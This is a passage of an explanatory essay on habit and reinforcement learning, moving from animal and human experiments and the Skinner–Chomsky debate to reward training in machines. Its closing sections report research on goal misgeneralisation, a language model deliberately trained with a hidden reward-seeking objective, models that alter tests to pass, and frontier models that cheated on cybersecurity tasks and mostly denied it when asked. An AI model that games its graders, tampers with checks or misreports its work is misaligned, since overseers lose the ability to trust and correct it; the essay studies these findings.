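Manusky and colleagues then reversed the contingency. The drink now came every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the wait, so the mice could get the most drinks by not pressing. Over an hour, the mice with longer training pressed more and got fewer drinks than those with less training. They still pressed more in an unrewarded test the next day.

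The researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum by using a virus to give its neurons an artificial receptor, then activating the receptor with a drug. Control mice received the drug but had no receptor. With the region silenced, mice trained for seven days passed both tests, much like mice trained for two. Silencing made no such difference to the mice trained for two days, which were already passing. The silencing experiment shared some control mice with the comparison of short and long training, so the two results aren't fully independent. But the silencing result is hard to explain if long training had erased what the mice knew about pressing.

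### Trying to train habits into people

Psychologists have had great trouble getting people to form habits in the laboratory. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the first success in 2009. In a brain scanner, 31 people pressed keys to earn M&Ms and corn chips, 16 of them for one day and 15 for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

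de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to get a similar effect of training, twice with Tricomi's own task.

| What people worked for | What removed its value | People | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an electric shock | Disconnecting the electrodes from one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding an unpleasant noise | Removing one earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
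| Coins that counted towards a prize | An announcement that some coins now cost points | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal |
| Snacks, in New York | Eating one snack until they wanted no more | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam | Eating one snack until they wanted no more | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

All five experiments showed that people responded to the change in value. In the shock experiment, for example, responses fell by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by only 2% for the other. But extra training didn't reliably make people less sensitive to the change. The noise experiment gave weak evidence of stronger habits after 48 trials than after 4, but none after 96. In each of the last three experiments, a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect of training over some effect by about four to one, which is moderate evidence.

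Perhaps three days is too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, and some took 254. Alternatively, people may form habits quickly but overrule them when they have time to think. If so, they should act on their habits more often when hurried.

In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught people to match four responses to four signals, either in one session or over four days. They then swapped the correct responses for two of the signals. People with more practice made more of the old responses, but only when they had very little time to prepare. This is good evidence that practice leaves a response ready even when the person means to do something else. The experiment changed the correct response rather than the worth of an outcome, so it wasn't a devaluation test. Other researchers changed the worth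 of outcomes under time pressure and found that practice made people slower to switch to a new response.

Time pressure doesn't always work, though. In de Wit's coin experiment, each signal appeared for only one second and practice still made no difference, perhaps because a second is long enough for people to stop themselves.

### When people still want the snack

Two more replications of Tricomi's experiment, one across several laboratories and one in a scanner, also found no effect of extra training. But most participants kept pressing for the snack they had supposedly had enough of. The researchers concluded that the task produced habits so easily that one day of training was enough.

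In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot, so they could have been saving it for later. Some may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment, or pressed the keys out of boredom.

To find out, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth money. After one or three days of training, they told participants that one of the two would now reduce their pay. Of the 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and many of the others changed it somewhat. More training made a clear change more likely (77% after three days, 56% after one), the opposite of what we would expect if practice had given them habits.

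People who rated the spoiled reward as more pleasant adjusted their pressing less. The correlation between how well devaluation had worked and how far behaviour changed was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two snack experiments and found similar but weaker correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. They also noticed that the usual way of sorting participants could classify someone who had never pressed for the spoiled reward as insensitive, because that person had hardly pressed during training either.

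These correlations are too small to show that everyone who kept pressing still wanted the reward. Telling people that gold now costs them money may prompt more careful thought than feeding them crisps until they are full, and the study had no comparison group that ate snacks. Contrary to the study's prediction that all participants would form a single goal-directed group, the best statistical fit had two groups. Still, we shouldn't call an action a habit until we have checked that each person has stopped wanting what it produces.

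### Habits from repetition

Thorndike and the theory of model-free learning both treat a habit as something that reward builds. In "Habits Without Values" (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig propose that repetition builds it. In their model, the habit strength H of each action in a given situation changes as follows:

ΔH(a) = α [c(a) − H(a)]

Here c(a) is 1 if the animal has just performed action a and 0 if it did something else, and α is a learning rate. The equation has no term for reward. If α is 0.05 and a rat presses every time it sees the lever, H for pressing rises from zero to 0.40 after 10 presses and to 0.99 after 100. Spoiling the pellets doesn't change H, so this model also predicts that a well-practised rat will fail the devaluation test.

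Reward still matters because a separate goal-directed process uses it to choose actions. The rat first presses because it wants pellets, and repeated pressing forms the habit. In the model, habits gain more control when actions have little influence on rewards, which would explain why habits appear sooner on interval schedules.

The two accounts make different predictions about an action that an animal performs often for a small reward. If a rat has pressed one lever 500 times for a large reward and another 500 times for a tiny one, a theory of stored values predicts a much stronger tendency to press the first. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's equation predicts that the two habits will be equally strong.

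Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) report a brain signal that fits the equation in "Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal". They trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. As the mice moved, dopamine activity at the rear of the striatum behaved like the term c(a) − H(a). It was large when an action was unusual for that sound and shrank as the action became routine. Manipulating the signal changed how strongly the mice came to connect a sound with an action. Their modelling showed that this signal alone can't teach a mouse which action earns a reward, since it would strengthen a repeated mistake just as readily. Combined with the ordinary reward error, it helps make the successful response stable.

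Evidence from people also casts doubt on the idea that habits are stored values. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that estimated people's model-free learning from their choices in a separate task. The estimates were unrelated to how the same people performed when an outcome lost its value.

But repetition can't be the whole explanation either. Thorndike's law of exercise held that use alone strengthens a connection. He gave it up around 1930, partly because people who drew thousands of lines with their eyes shut, and never learned how long the lines were, didn't come to favour the lengths they had drawn most often. In a more recent experiment by Bouton's group, some rats could earn a pellet during every tone. Others had the same number of rewarded tones with unrewarded ones in between, so they had more occasions to press, but only the rats with no unrewarded tones formed a habit. Miller,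 Shenhav and Ludvig could reply that the other rats also had a strong habit that wasn't controlling their behaviour, but they would need to explain why uncertainty about the pellet kept it from taking over.

If habits come mainly from repetition, the law of effect remains a good description of what animals do, because actions that bring food become more frequent, but Thorndike's explanation of it would be wrong. On the newer account, a rat starts pressing a lever because it expects food and wants it, and repeated pressing, rather than satisfaction from the food, strengthens the connection between the lever and pressing.

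## Can reinforcement explain language, instructions and planning in people?

People constantly do things for the first time, whereas a well-trained rat has pressed its lever hundreds of times. People say sentences they have never heard, follow instructions they have just received, and make a move in a game because of what it will allow three moves later. Skinner thought the principles he had found in rats and pigeons would also explain this behaviour, and he spent more than twenty years trying to show that they could explain language.

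### Skinner's account of speech

Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) interprets everyday speech and reports no new experiments. Skinner defined verbal behaviour as behaviour that other people reinforce, and classified utterances by what controls them. Suppose a child says "water". If she is thirsty and the word has usually got her a drink, it is a *mand*, Skinner's term for requests and commands. If she says it because she sees a lake, it is a *tact*, which names or describes something. If she is repeating what her father just said, it is an *echoic*, and if she is answering the question "What do fish swim in?", it is an *intraverbal*. For Skinner these are four separate operants, and a child could learn one without the others.

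He explained grammar with a further class, the *autoclitic*, which is speech that responds to the speaker's own speech. Examples are "I recall", "not", "all", word endings and word order. On this account, a speaker who sees that Sam has rented a leaky boat starts with the responses "rent", "boat", "leak" and "Sam", then arranges and qualifies them to make a sentence.

### Chomsky's objections

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) argued that Skinner's terms have clear meanings only in the laboratory. They cover almost no speech if we apply them literally, and if we apply them loosely, they are new names for ordinary ideas such as wanting and meaning.

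Chomsky first criticised Skinner's use of "stimulus". Skinner held that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. But she might have said "Tilted", "Hideous" or "Hanging too low". Skinner could find a property to match each remark only after hearing it, so the stimulus doesn't help us predict what she will say. It doesn't explain names either, since Chomsky had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without either of them in front of him.

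Skinner's idea of response strength was also unclear when applied to speech. He measured the strength of a rat's response by how often it pressed a lever, but for speech he added signs such as loudness, speed and repetition. Chomsky pointed out that, by these measures, the best way to praise a friend's painting would be to shriek "Beautiful!" immediately and repeatedly, although a long silence followed by a murmur might please the friend just as much.

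Of Skinner's terms, "reinforcement" held up worst. Skinner wrote that a child playing alone is automatically reinforced by making aeroplane noises, and that a writer may be reinforced by reaching readers over centuries. If a reinforcer can arrive after the writer is dead, "he is reinforced by it" seems to mean only that he wants or likes it. "Deprivation" has the same problem, because our only evidence that someone is deprived of salt may be that she said "Pass the salt".

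Chomsky also denied that learning requires reinforcement. He cited latent learning in rats, and monkeys that learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was a thirty-second look out of a window. A young child of immigrants may pick up perfect speech from other children in the street, while the parents never master its subtleties despite trying hard. He found no evidence that adults must carefully shape a child's speech.

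Chomsky's most important objection concerned grammar. We understand new sentences all the time, even when they don't resemble familiar ones in any simple way. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "Marking papers can be a nuisance" seem to put words into the same frame. But if we replace "can be", we have to say that struggling artists *are* a nuisance and that marking papers *is* one. Speakers must therefore respond to a structure that the order of the words doesn't show. Chomsky thought that each speaker has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language. He also thought that children acquire this grammar so quickly and uniformly that they must be specially equipped to learn it. He admitted that nobody knew how much of this equipment was inborn.

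### MacCorquodale's reply

Skinner didn't answer. In a later lecture, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he said, "No doubt I was shirking a responsibility", and welcomed the reply that psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale had since published.

In *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, MacCorquodale (1970) treated Skinner's book as a hypothesis that speech obeys the same laws as other operant behaviour. Chomsky had shown that this hypothesis was untested, not that it was false. MacCorquodale also complained that much of the review attacked the views of other behaviourists. For example, Chomsky had argued at length against the view that reinforcers work by reducing drives such as hunger, while acknowledging in passing that Skinner rejected it.

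MacCorquodale replied that the painting makes many remarks more likely, and that the listener, the preceding question and the speaker's present needs determine which one occurs. This is a fair but limited answer. If a teacher has just asked which school the painter belonged to, we can predict "Dutch" before anyone says it. In 1950, Paul Meehl had already answered the charge that the law of effect is true by definition. Once we know that praise strengthens one of a child's actions, we can predict that it will strengthen others, and that prediction might be wrong.

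Some of Chomsky's other points were unfair. He wrote that on Skinner's account nobody would respond properly to "Your money or your life" without having been killed before. Skinner's account requires only past threats that led to some injury. But it doesn't specify which past threats count, the same difficulty it had with Dennett's robbery.

MacCorquodale was less convincing about grammar. He argued that describing the structure of sentences doesn't explain why people say them. He was right, since we couldn't use a complete grammar of English to predict when someone will ask for salt. But a theory of speech must also explain why a speaker uses "are" after "struggling artists" and "is" after "marking papers", even the first time she says either phrase. Skinner named this ability with his term "autoclitics", but he didn't specify how past reinforcement would produce it.

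The classification of utterances has proved more useful than the theory of grammar. *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* credits it with a fundamental role in treating young children with language delays, though it inspired much less basic research than Skinner's work with animals. A therapist who finds that a child can name a biscuit but never asks for one can teach the request directly. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* objects to textbooks that present Chomsky as the outright winner, but concedes that Skinner overstated his case.

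### What language models add

Language models provide a new kind of evidence because they produce grammatical sentences without a built-in grammar. They learn mainly by predicting text. Given "Struggling artists", a model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and training adjusts its weights to make the word that did come next more probable. A model can learn a great deal about English this way before anyone has rewarded it for producing a sentence.

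*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) suggests that the success of these models should make us return to Skinner, among others, because he treated language as a skill that the environment shapes. This conflates learning from experience with learning through reinforcement. The models support the view that a learner can extract much of grammar from experience. But Skinner held that people learn to speak through the consequences of speaking, and learning to predict text doesn't depend on those consequences. It is more like the learning of Tolman's rats, which learned a maze without food rewards.

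The models also learn from several orders of magnitude more text than a child hears, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which describes a competition to narrow this gap by training models on 10 or 100 million words. The results with child-sized data are mixed. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) reviews one study in which a small model trained on 5 million words of speech to children matched a much larger model, trained on 30 billion words, in a grammar test with a simple vocabulary. In another study, models trained on such speech failed to learn how English forms questions. To turn "The boy who is happy can sing" into a question, we move "can" to the front, although "is" comes first. The models tended to learn rules based on the order of the words, as Chomsky would expect of a learner without innate knowledge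 of grammar.

Researchers can also test whether reward adds anything to language learning. Parents seldom correct a child's grammar, but they often respond in ways that could act as reinforcement. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained small models to predict speech addressed to children. They then rewarded the models for producing the kinds of sentence that had drawn a particular response from a parent in recorded conversations.

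| What parents tended to do after such sentences | Change in the chance of a grammatical sentence, after 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the child's sentence structure | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Not ask for clarification ("huh?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledge it ("okay") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Respond with warmth | −3.8 | −3.1 |
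| Stay close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The first row fits Skinner's view surprisingly well. When a child says "I eat" and hears "Mommy eats too", the reply supports a structure that works, without the mother intending to teach grammar. The last row may reflect parents' habit of rephrasing mistakes. If a parent corrects a child's sentence but keeps its meaning, a reward for staying close to the meaning will also reward the mistake.

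However, none of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on tests of choosing a grammatical sentence over a nearly identical ungrammatical one. When Liu and colleagues rewarded grammar directly, those scores rose, so the method could work. The rewards taken from parents seem to have changed the sentences the models tended to produce without clearly improving their grammatical ability, though the tests may have missed the kinds of mistake that children make.

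Padovani and colleagues got a similar result with a larger model trained on 10 million words of family dialogue. It scored 56% on a standard grammar test, where guessing would give 50%, and between 55% and 56% after training with four different rewards. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and Cotterell (2025) rewarded a model when a listener could use its message to answer a question. The model's behaviour changed, but Padovani and colleagues report that its performance on language tests didn't improve.

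All these models had learned to predict text before they received any reward, so the experiments measure only what reward adds to that. They also leave out most of a child's life, including gestures, tone of voice and the things people are talking about. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) warn in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* against assuming that today's research is the limit of what models can tell us about language. But the evidence so far partly supports both Skinner and Chomsky. Experience seems able to teach more grammar than Chomsky's argument suggested, but most of that learning seems to come from something other than reinforcement.

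### When people follow the rule and ignore the reward

Instructions let people learn faster than they would through reinforcement. A cook can learn how long to bake a cake through years of tasting, or can read "40 minutes" in a recipe. In the 1960s Skinner called behaviour learned through experience *contingency-shaped* and behaviour guided by instructions *rule-governed*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that rules are "derived from contingencies", since a rule specifies a situation, a response and a consequence. On this account, the recipe works because somebody found the baking time by trial and error, and the cook follows it because following recipes has usually turned out well.

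In 1966 Kaufman, Baron and Kopp showed that instructions can affect people's behaviour more than the reinforcement schedule itself. Their participants all worked on the same schedule, in which a response earned money at unpredictable times, about once a minute. Those told that the money depended on the number of responses responded very fast, while those told that it became available at fixed times responded slowly. These differences lasted for hours.

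However, people lost little by following the false instructions, because pressing faster on an interval schedule barely raises earnings. Mark Galizio (1979) had people turn a handle to avoid losing money, with labels telling them how often they needed to turn it. They kept following a wrong label when doing so lost them nothing, but stopped once it led to losses.

Contact with a new reinforcement schedule doesn't always change how people respond when they have been given instructions. In 1981 Shimoff, Catania and Matthews got students to press slowly, either by reinforcing slow pressing step by step or by instructing them. They then changed the schedule so that faster pressing earned more. The students who had learned from reinforcement usually sped up, but the instructed students often stayed slow, even when some of their presses had met the new conditions.

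Language may explain why people respond to rewards so differently from pigeons and rats. When a reward becomes available at fixed intervals, rats pause and then speed up, but human adults often respond steadily or wait and press once or twice at the end. In the 1980s Lowe, Beasty and Bentall found that infants too young to talk behaved like the animals, while children of about five and over behaved like adults. They suggested that older children tell themselves rules. That fits the results, although children change in many other ways between infancy and school.

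Suppose someone tells you, "When the timer rings, take the cake out." You don't move until the timer rings, and by then the speaker may have left the house. Some behaviour analysts therefore say that a rule changes the effect of other stimuli rather than prompting the action directly, so that the timer now prompts you to open the oven. This is a reasonable description, but the change has to last from the instruction to the ring, so some state inside you must preserve it.

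Whether that state includes a goal depends on the instruction. "Press slowly" specifies an action but no outcome. A person who still obeys it after the schedule changes may look like a rat with a habit, although she has had almost no practice. She may also have a goal that the experimenter didn't consider, such as cooperating with the experiment. Amir and colleagues point out that people's preferences in an experiment needn't match the rewards its designer chose. Other instructions work only because the person already represents an outcome. When de Wit and colleagues announced that some coins would now take points away, people stopped working for those coins without first losing any points.

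Instructions can also change how people learn from rewards. In 2009 Bradley Doll and colleagues falsely told people that a particular symbol was likely to be correct, and they went on favouring it despite evidence that it wasn't. The best explanation was that they gave more weight to outcomes that agreed with the advice. Suppose the symbol is correct 40% of the time, and a person has a learning rate of 0.3 after a success but only 0.1 after a failure. Her estimate V stops changing, on average, when

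0.4 × 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.6 × 0.1 × V

This gives V = 0.67, so she keeps overrating the symbol however long she plays. A sentence she heard at the start has changed what she learned from the same rewards.

### A rare transition and a lucky reward

To find out whether people make plans of their own, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the *two-step task* in "Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors" (2011). On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to one pair of symbols, X, on 70% of trials and to another pair, Y, on 30%. For B, these percentages are reversed. The person then chooses a symbol from that pair and may win money. The chances of winning change gradually, so the person has to keep learning.

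The informative trials are those where A leads to Y, the rare transition, and the person then wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a win followed that choice. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because Y now looks better and B usually leads there.

Suppose everything starts with a value of 0.5, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. After a win at Y, the value of Y rises to 0.75. The model-based values are then:

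- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-free learner ignores the transitions and raises A itself to 0.75.

| What followed the choice of A | Model-free values (A, B) | Next choice | Model-based values (A, B) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 0.75, 0.50 | A | 0.675, 0.575 | A |
| Common transition, loss | 0.25, 0.50 | B | 0.325, 0.425 | B |
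| Rare transition, win | 0.75, 0.50 | A | 0.575, 0.675 | B |
| Rare transition, loss | 0.25, 0.50 | B | 0.425, 0.325 | A |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both model-free learning and planning in people's choices. People tended to repeat a choice after a win, as model-free learning predicts, but this tendency depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Researchers usually concluded that people combine the two methods, and many later studies used the task to measure how much each person plans.

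Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan questioned half of this conclusion in "Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?" (2015). They showed that a learner could produce the planner's pattern without planning. It would only have to remember where the last trial ended and whether it won, and learn by reward to choose A after a win at X, B after a win at Y, and the opposite after losses. These four responses match the last column of the table. This possibility is a particular worry for animals that practise the task for thousands of trials. A person who plays for an hour after reading how the task works has much less opportunity to form such habits.

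"Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task" (2020), by Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, argues that people who seem partly model-free may be planning with a mistaken idea of the task. For example, someone might believe that the first symbol they choose can itself bring bad luck, and so avoid it after a loss even when the transition was rare. Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners with mistaken beliefs, and the standard analysis classified them as partly model-free. They then gave real participants a fuller explanation of the task, with a story that made sense of the transitions, and these people behaved almost entirely like planners.

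This second criticism seems stronger for people, because better instructions changed the result without any change in the rewards. This also makes the task a poor measure of habit, since a low planning score could mean that someone relies on stored values or that she misunderstood the instructions.

### Remembering what worked

People may mostly plan in the two-step task, and Anne Collins has cast doubt on whether they rely on model-free learning even in simpler tasks. In her experiments, people see one picture at a time and learn by trial and error which of three keys is correct for it. Some blocks have two pictures and others have as many as six. A model-free learner stores separate values for each picture, so the number of other pictures shouldn't matter. But people learn much more slowly with six, even when compared after the same number of attempts at each picture. With two pictures,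 they can simply remember the right answer.

Collins and Michael Frank originally explained this by combining working memory, which is fast but holds only a few items, with slower reinforcement learning. In "A Habit and Working Memory Model as an Alternative Account of Human Reward-Based Learning" (2025), Collins argues that the slower process strengthens the connection between a picture and whatever key the person presses, even when the answer is wrong, and that it doesn't learn values.

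Value learning and learning by repetition have opposite effects after a mistake. Suppose each key starts with a strength of 0.33 and the learning rate is 0.2. If the person presses the wrong key, value learning lowers that key's strength to 0.27, which makes the person less likely to repeat the mistake. Learning by repetition raises it to 0.47. When there were many pictures to remember, people repeated their errors more than value learning could explain. The habit of repeating earlier choices is useful only because working memory usually gets people to press the right key, so they mostly repeat correct choices.

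This resembles Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's theory of habits. The person remembers and uses the feedback "correct", which doesn't directly strengthen the response. But Collins's tasks are short, and each picture has one right answer. When rewards are uncertain and people must average over many outcomes, memory for the last few trials is less useful and stored values may matter more.

### How far ahead do people look?

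The two-step task requires very little foresight, and chess is too complicated for easy measurement. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a game of intermediate complexity in "Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay" (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. Each of the 36 squares can be empty or hold either player's piece, so there are at most 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, arrangements. Many of these can't occur in a real game, but players will still often face positions they have never seen.

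The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores a position by adding up features, such as three pieces in a row with a space for the fourth. It then searches through promising moves and the opponent's replies, scores the resulting positions, and drops the lines that score badly. It sometimes misses a feature, as people do. A player's planning depth is the number of moves ahead the model has to search to match that player's choices.

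Stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large collection of games from a mobile app, and they overlooked fewer features. Nobody can observe imagined moves directly, so estimates of how far ahead players looked depend on the model being roughly right. The model also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked on the board. This supports the model, because it could have fitted people's moves without predicting either.

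A player may well have learned from past wins how much three in a row is worth, and that looking ahead helps. But two players who agree on the value of every feature can still choose different moves in the same position if one has looked two moves further ahead. To predict each player's move, we need to know what she has considered.

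## What does reward training make a machine pursue?

Engineers who train a machine can record every situation it faced, every action it took and every reward that followed. Skinner never had nearly as complete a history for a person. Nobody can recover, for example, every win and loss that taught someone to play a board game. If a history of reinforcement is enough to explain behaviour, we should be able to predict from the machine's training record what it will pursue in a situation it has never faced.

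### What a reward changes

Many game-playing programs and language models learn by *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the weights of a neural network to make rewarded actions more probable. The simplest version, REINFORCE, changes the weights after each action as follows:

Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The last part of the formula, ∇ log π(a | s), gives the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. α is the learning rate. G is the *return*, the total reward that follows the action. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, writes the return at time t as:

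Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

Suppose a simple machine has one weight, w, and turns right at a fork with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If w starts at zero, it turns right half the time. If a right turn then earns a reward of 10, training raises w by the learning rate times the reward times the gradient, or 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. The machine will now turn right 62% of the time. A reward of 2 would have raised this to only 52%, and a reward of zero would have left it at 50%.

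So reward determines how far the weights move. The policy receives only the situation as input, not the reward, and the trained machine would go on turning right if somebody ended the training and switched the reward off. A network might come to represent reward because that helps it choose actions, but the formula doesn't require it to. Thorndike's cat likewise needn't think about satisfaction when it next turns the button.

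Most practical systems also train a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow, so that an action becomes more probable only if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated. The critic therefore does represent future reward, but it is used to help with training, and the policy can choose an action without it.

### Turner's case against reward as the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner builds an influential argument on this feature of the update. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that training by reward won't generally produce such a system.

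In his main example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward updates the robot's weights, strengthening whatever led it to do this, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its weights. It could press the button itself, but nothing it has learned so far gives it a reason to. If it cares about tidying up, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it tidy up less in future.

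Training selects systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they will seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. He also points out that natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, yet most people don't make leaving many descendants their aim in life.

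Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that it explores everything. Turner remarks that if these theorems applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually cross the world to get it. A robot that never tries the button will never receive the update that would make it press it again.

The argument shows that a system trained on reward need not want reward, but it doesn't show that it won't. Turner's own evidence from people is mixed. He thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, so they seem to care at least a little about something like reward. He has also narrowed the argument since publishing it. He withdrew a claim that policy-gradient methods always reinforce the computations that came before a reward, and now says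 that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods.

This restriction matters because a system can also use reward when it plans. Suppose a robot has learned to predict the reward from each possible plan, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. Successfully tidying up would earn 10, but the robot estimates a 90% chance of success, so it predicts an average reward of 9. If it predicts a certain 10 from pressing the button, it will press the button, even if it has never done so before. This robot is a reward optimiser by design. Even then, its past rewards may not determine what it does, because a robot that has been rewarded only for tidying might never have learned to predict any reward from the button.

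### Going right or getting the coin

The best-known demonstration that the same rewards can teach different goals uses CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still steered past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

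Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system remains capable in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what its designers intended, so it gets little reward. This differs from an ordinary failure to generalise, in which the character would blunder into an enemy or get stuck.

A comparison of two hypothetical players shows why the training didn't prevent it. One always reaches the coin, and the other always runs to the right-hand end. Both always survive, and the second happens to run into a randomly placed coin 55% of the time.

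| Training levels with a randomly placed coin | Average reward for seeking the coin | Average reward for going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 10 | 9.91 |
| 100% | 10 | 5.50 |

In the first row, no record of rewards could show which player the network resembles. The second row contains only a small difference, but the network became much better at going for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for a network to reach coins anywhere.

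*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a network trained with the coin on the right still got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was moved. A player that moved right whatever it saw, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so the network's result is weak evidence that it had partly learned to seek coins. Its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

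Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in other games. A network was rewarded for reaching a yellow line in a maze. Later, given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, keys came to work rather like a conditioned reinforcer. The character needed them to open chests, but only the chests earned a reward. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the network routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

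The word "goal" in these experiments refers to a pattern in behaviour. In the formal definition, a system has a goal if its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking players than under a mixture of unoptimised ones. This definition is close to Dennett's approach. More than one goal can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun network might have been heading for a tall wall that faces left, and the researchers had to run further experiments before favouring "move right". They also found that the critic had learned to value a location, whereas the policy had learned to go in a direction.

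Sutton's reward hypothesis doesn't help here, because CoinRun's designers correctly expressed their goal as a reward and the network still didn't acquire that goal.

### When the machine knows about its grader

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which has no information about its own training, modern language models are trained on many texts about how engineers train and test language models, so they could adopt the strategy of doing whatever gets a high score. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

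*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that this can happen. The researchers taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model then did other things it believed reward models rate highly, including some that the researchers had never reinforced. This is hard to explain with a theory that refers only to responses strengthened in the past. But the researchers set out to create such a model, so their experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

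What a model learns about its training can also change its behaviour without any reward. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained Anthropic's model Claude on documents about whether Claude tends to exploit flaws in its rewards. The documents contained no demonstrations, yet they could make Claude exploit such flaws more or less often. A complete record of Claude's rewards would omit the cause of this change, as it would for a person who changed her behaviour after reading instructions.

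Turner's robot had no thoughts about reward, so the updates had none to strengthen. A language model may have such thoughts before reward training begins. A thought such as "the tests check only the last line" could then lead to a successful action and become more influential. Turner acknowledged that starting from a trained language model changes the situation in ways he hadn't analysed.

### How often models cheat

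*Reward hacking* means finding an unintended way to get a high reward. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that developers began to encounter it in language models as they turned to reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing software. For example, a model might alter the tests that check its program. Reward-seeking is one possible explanation for this behaviour, but a model could also alter tests because doing so has worked before, without representing a grader.

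*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could take shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from nearby files. The models took the shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending partly on how their developers had trained them after the initial training to predict text.

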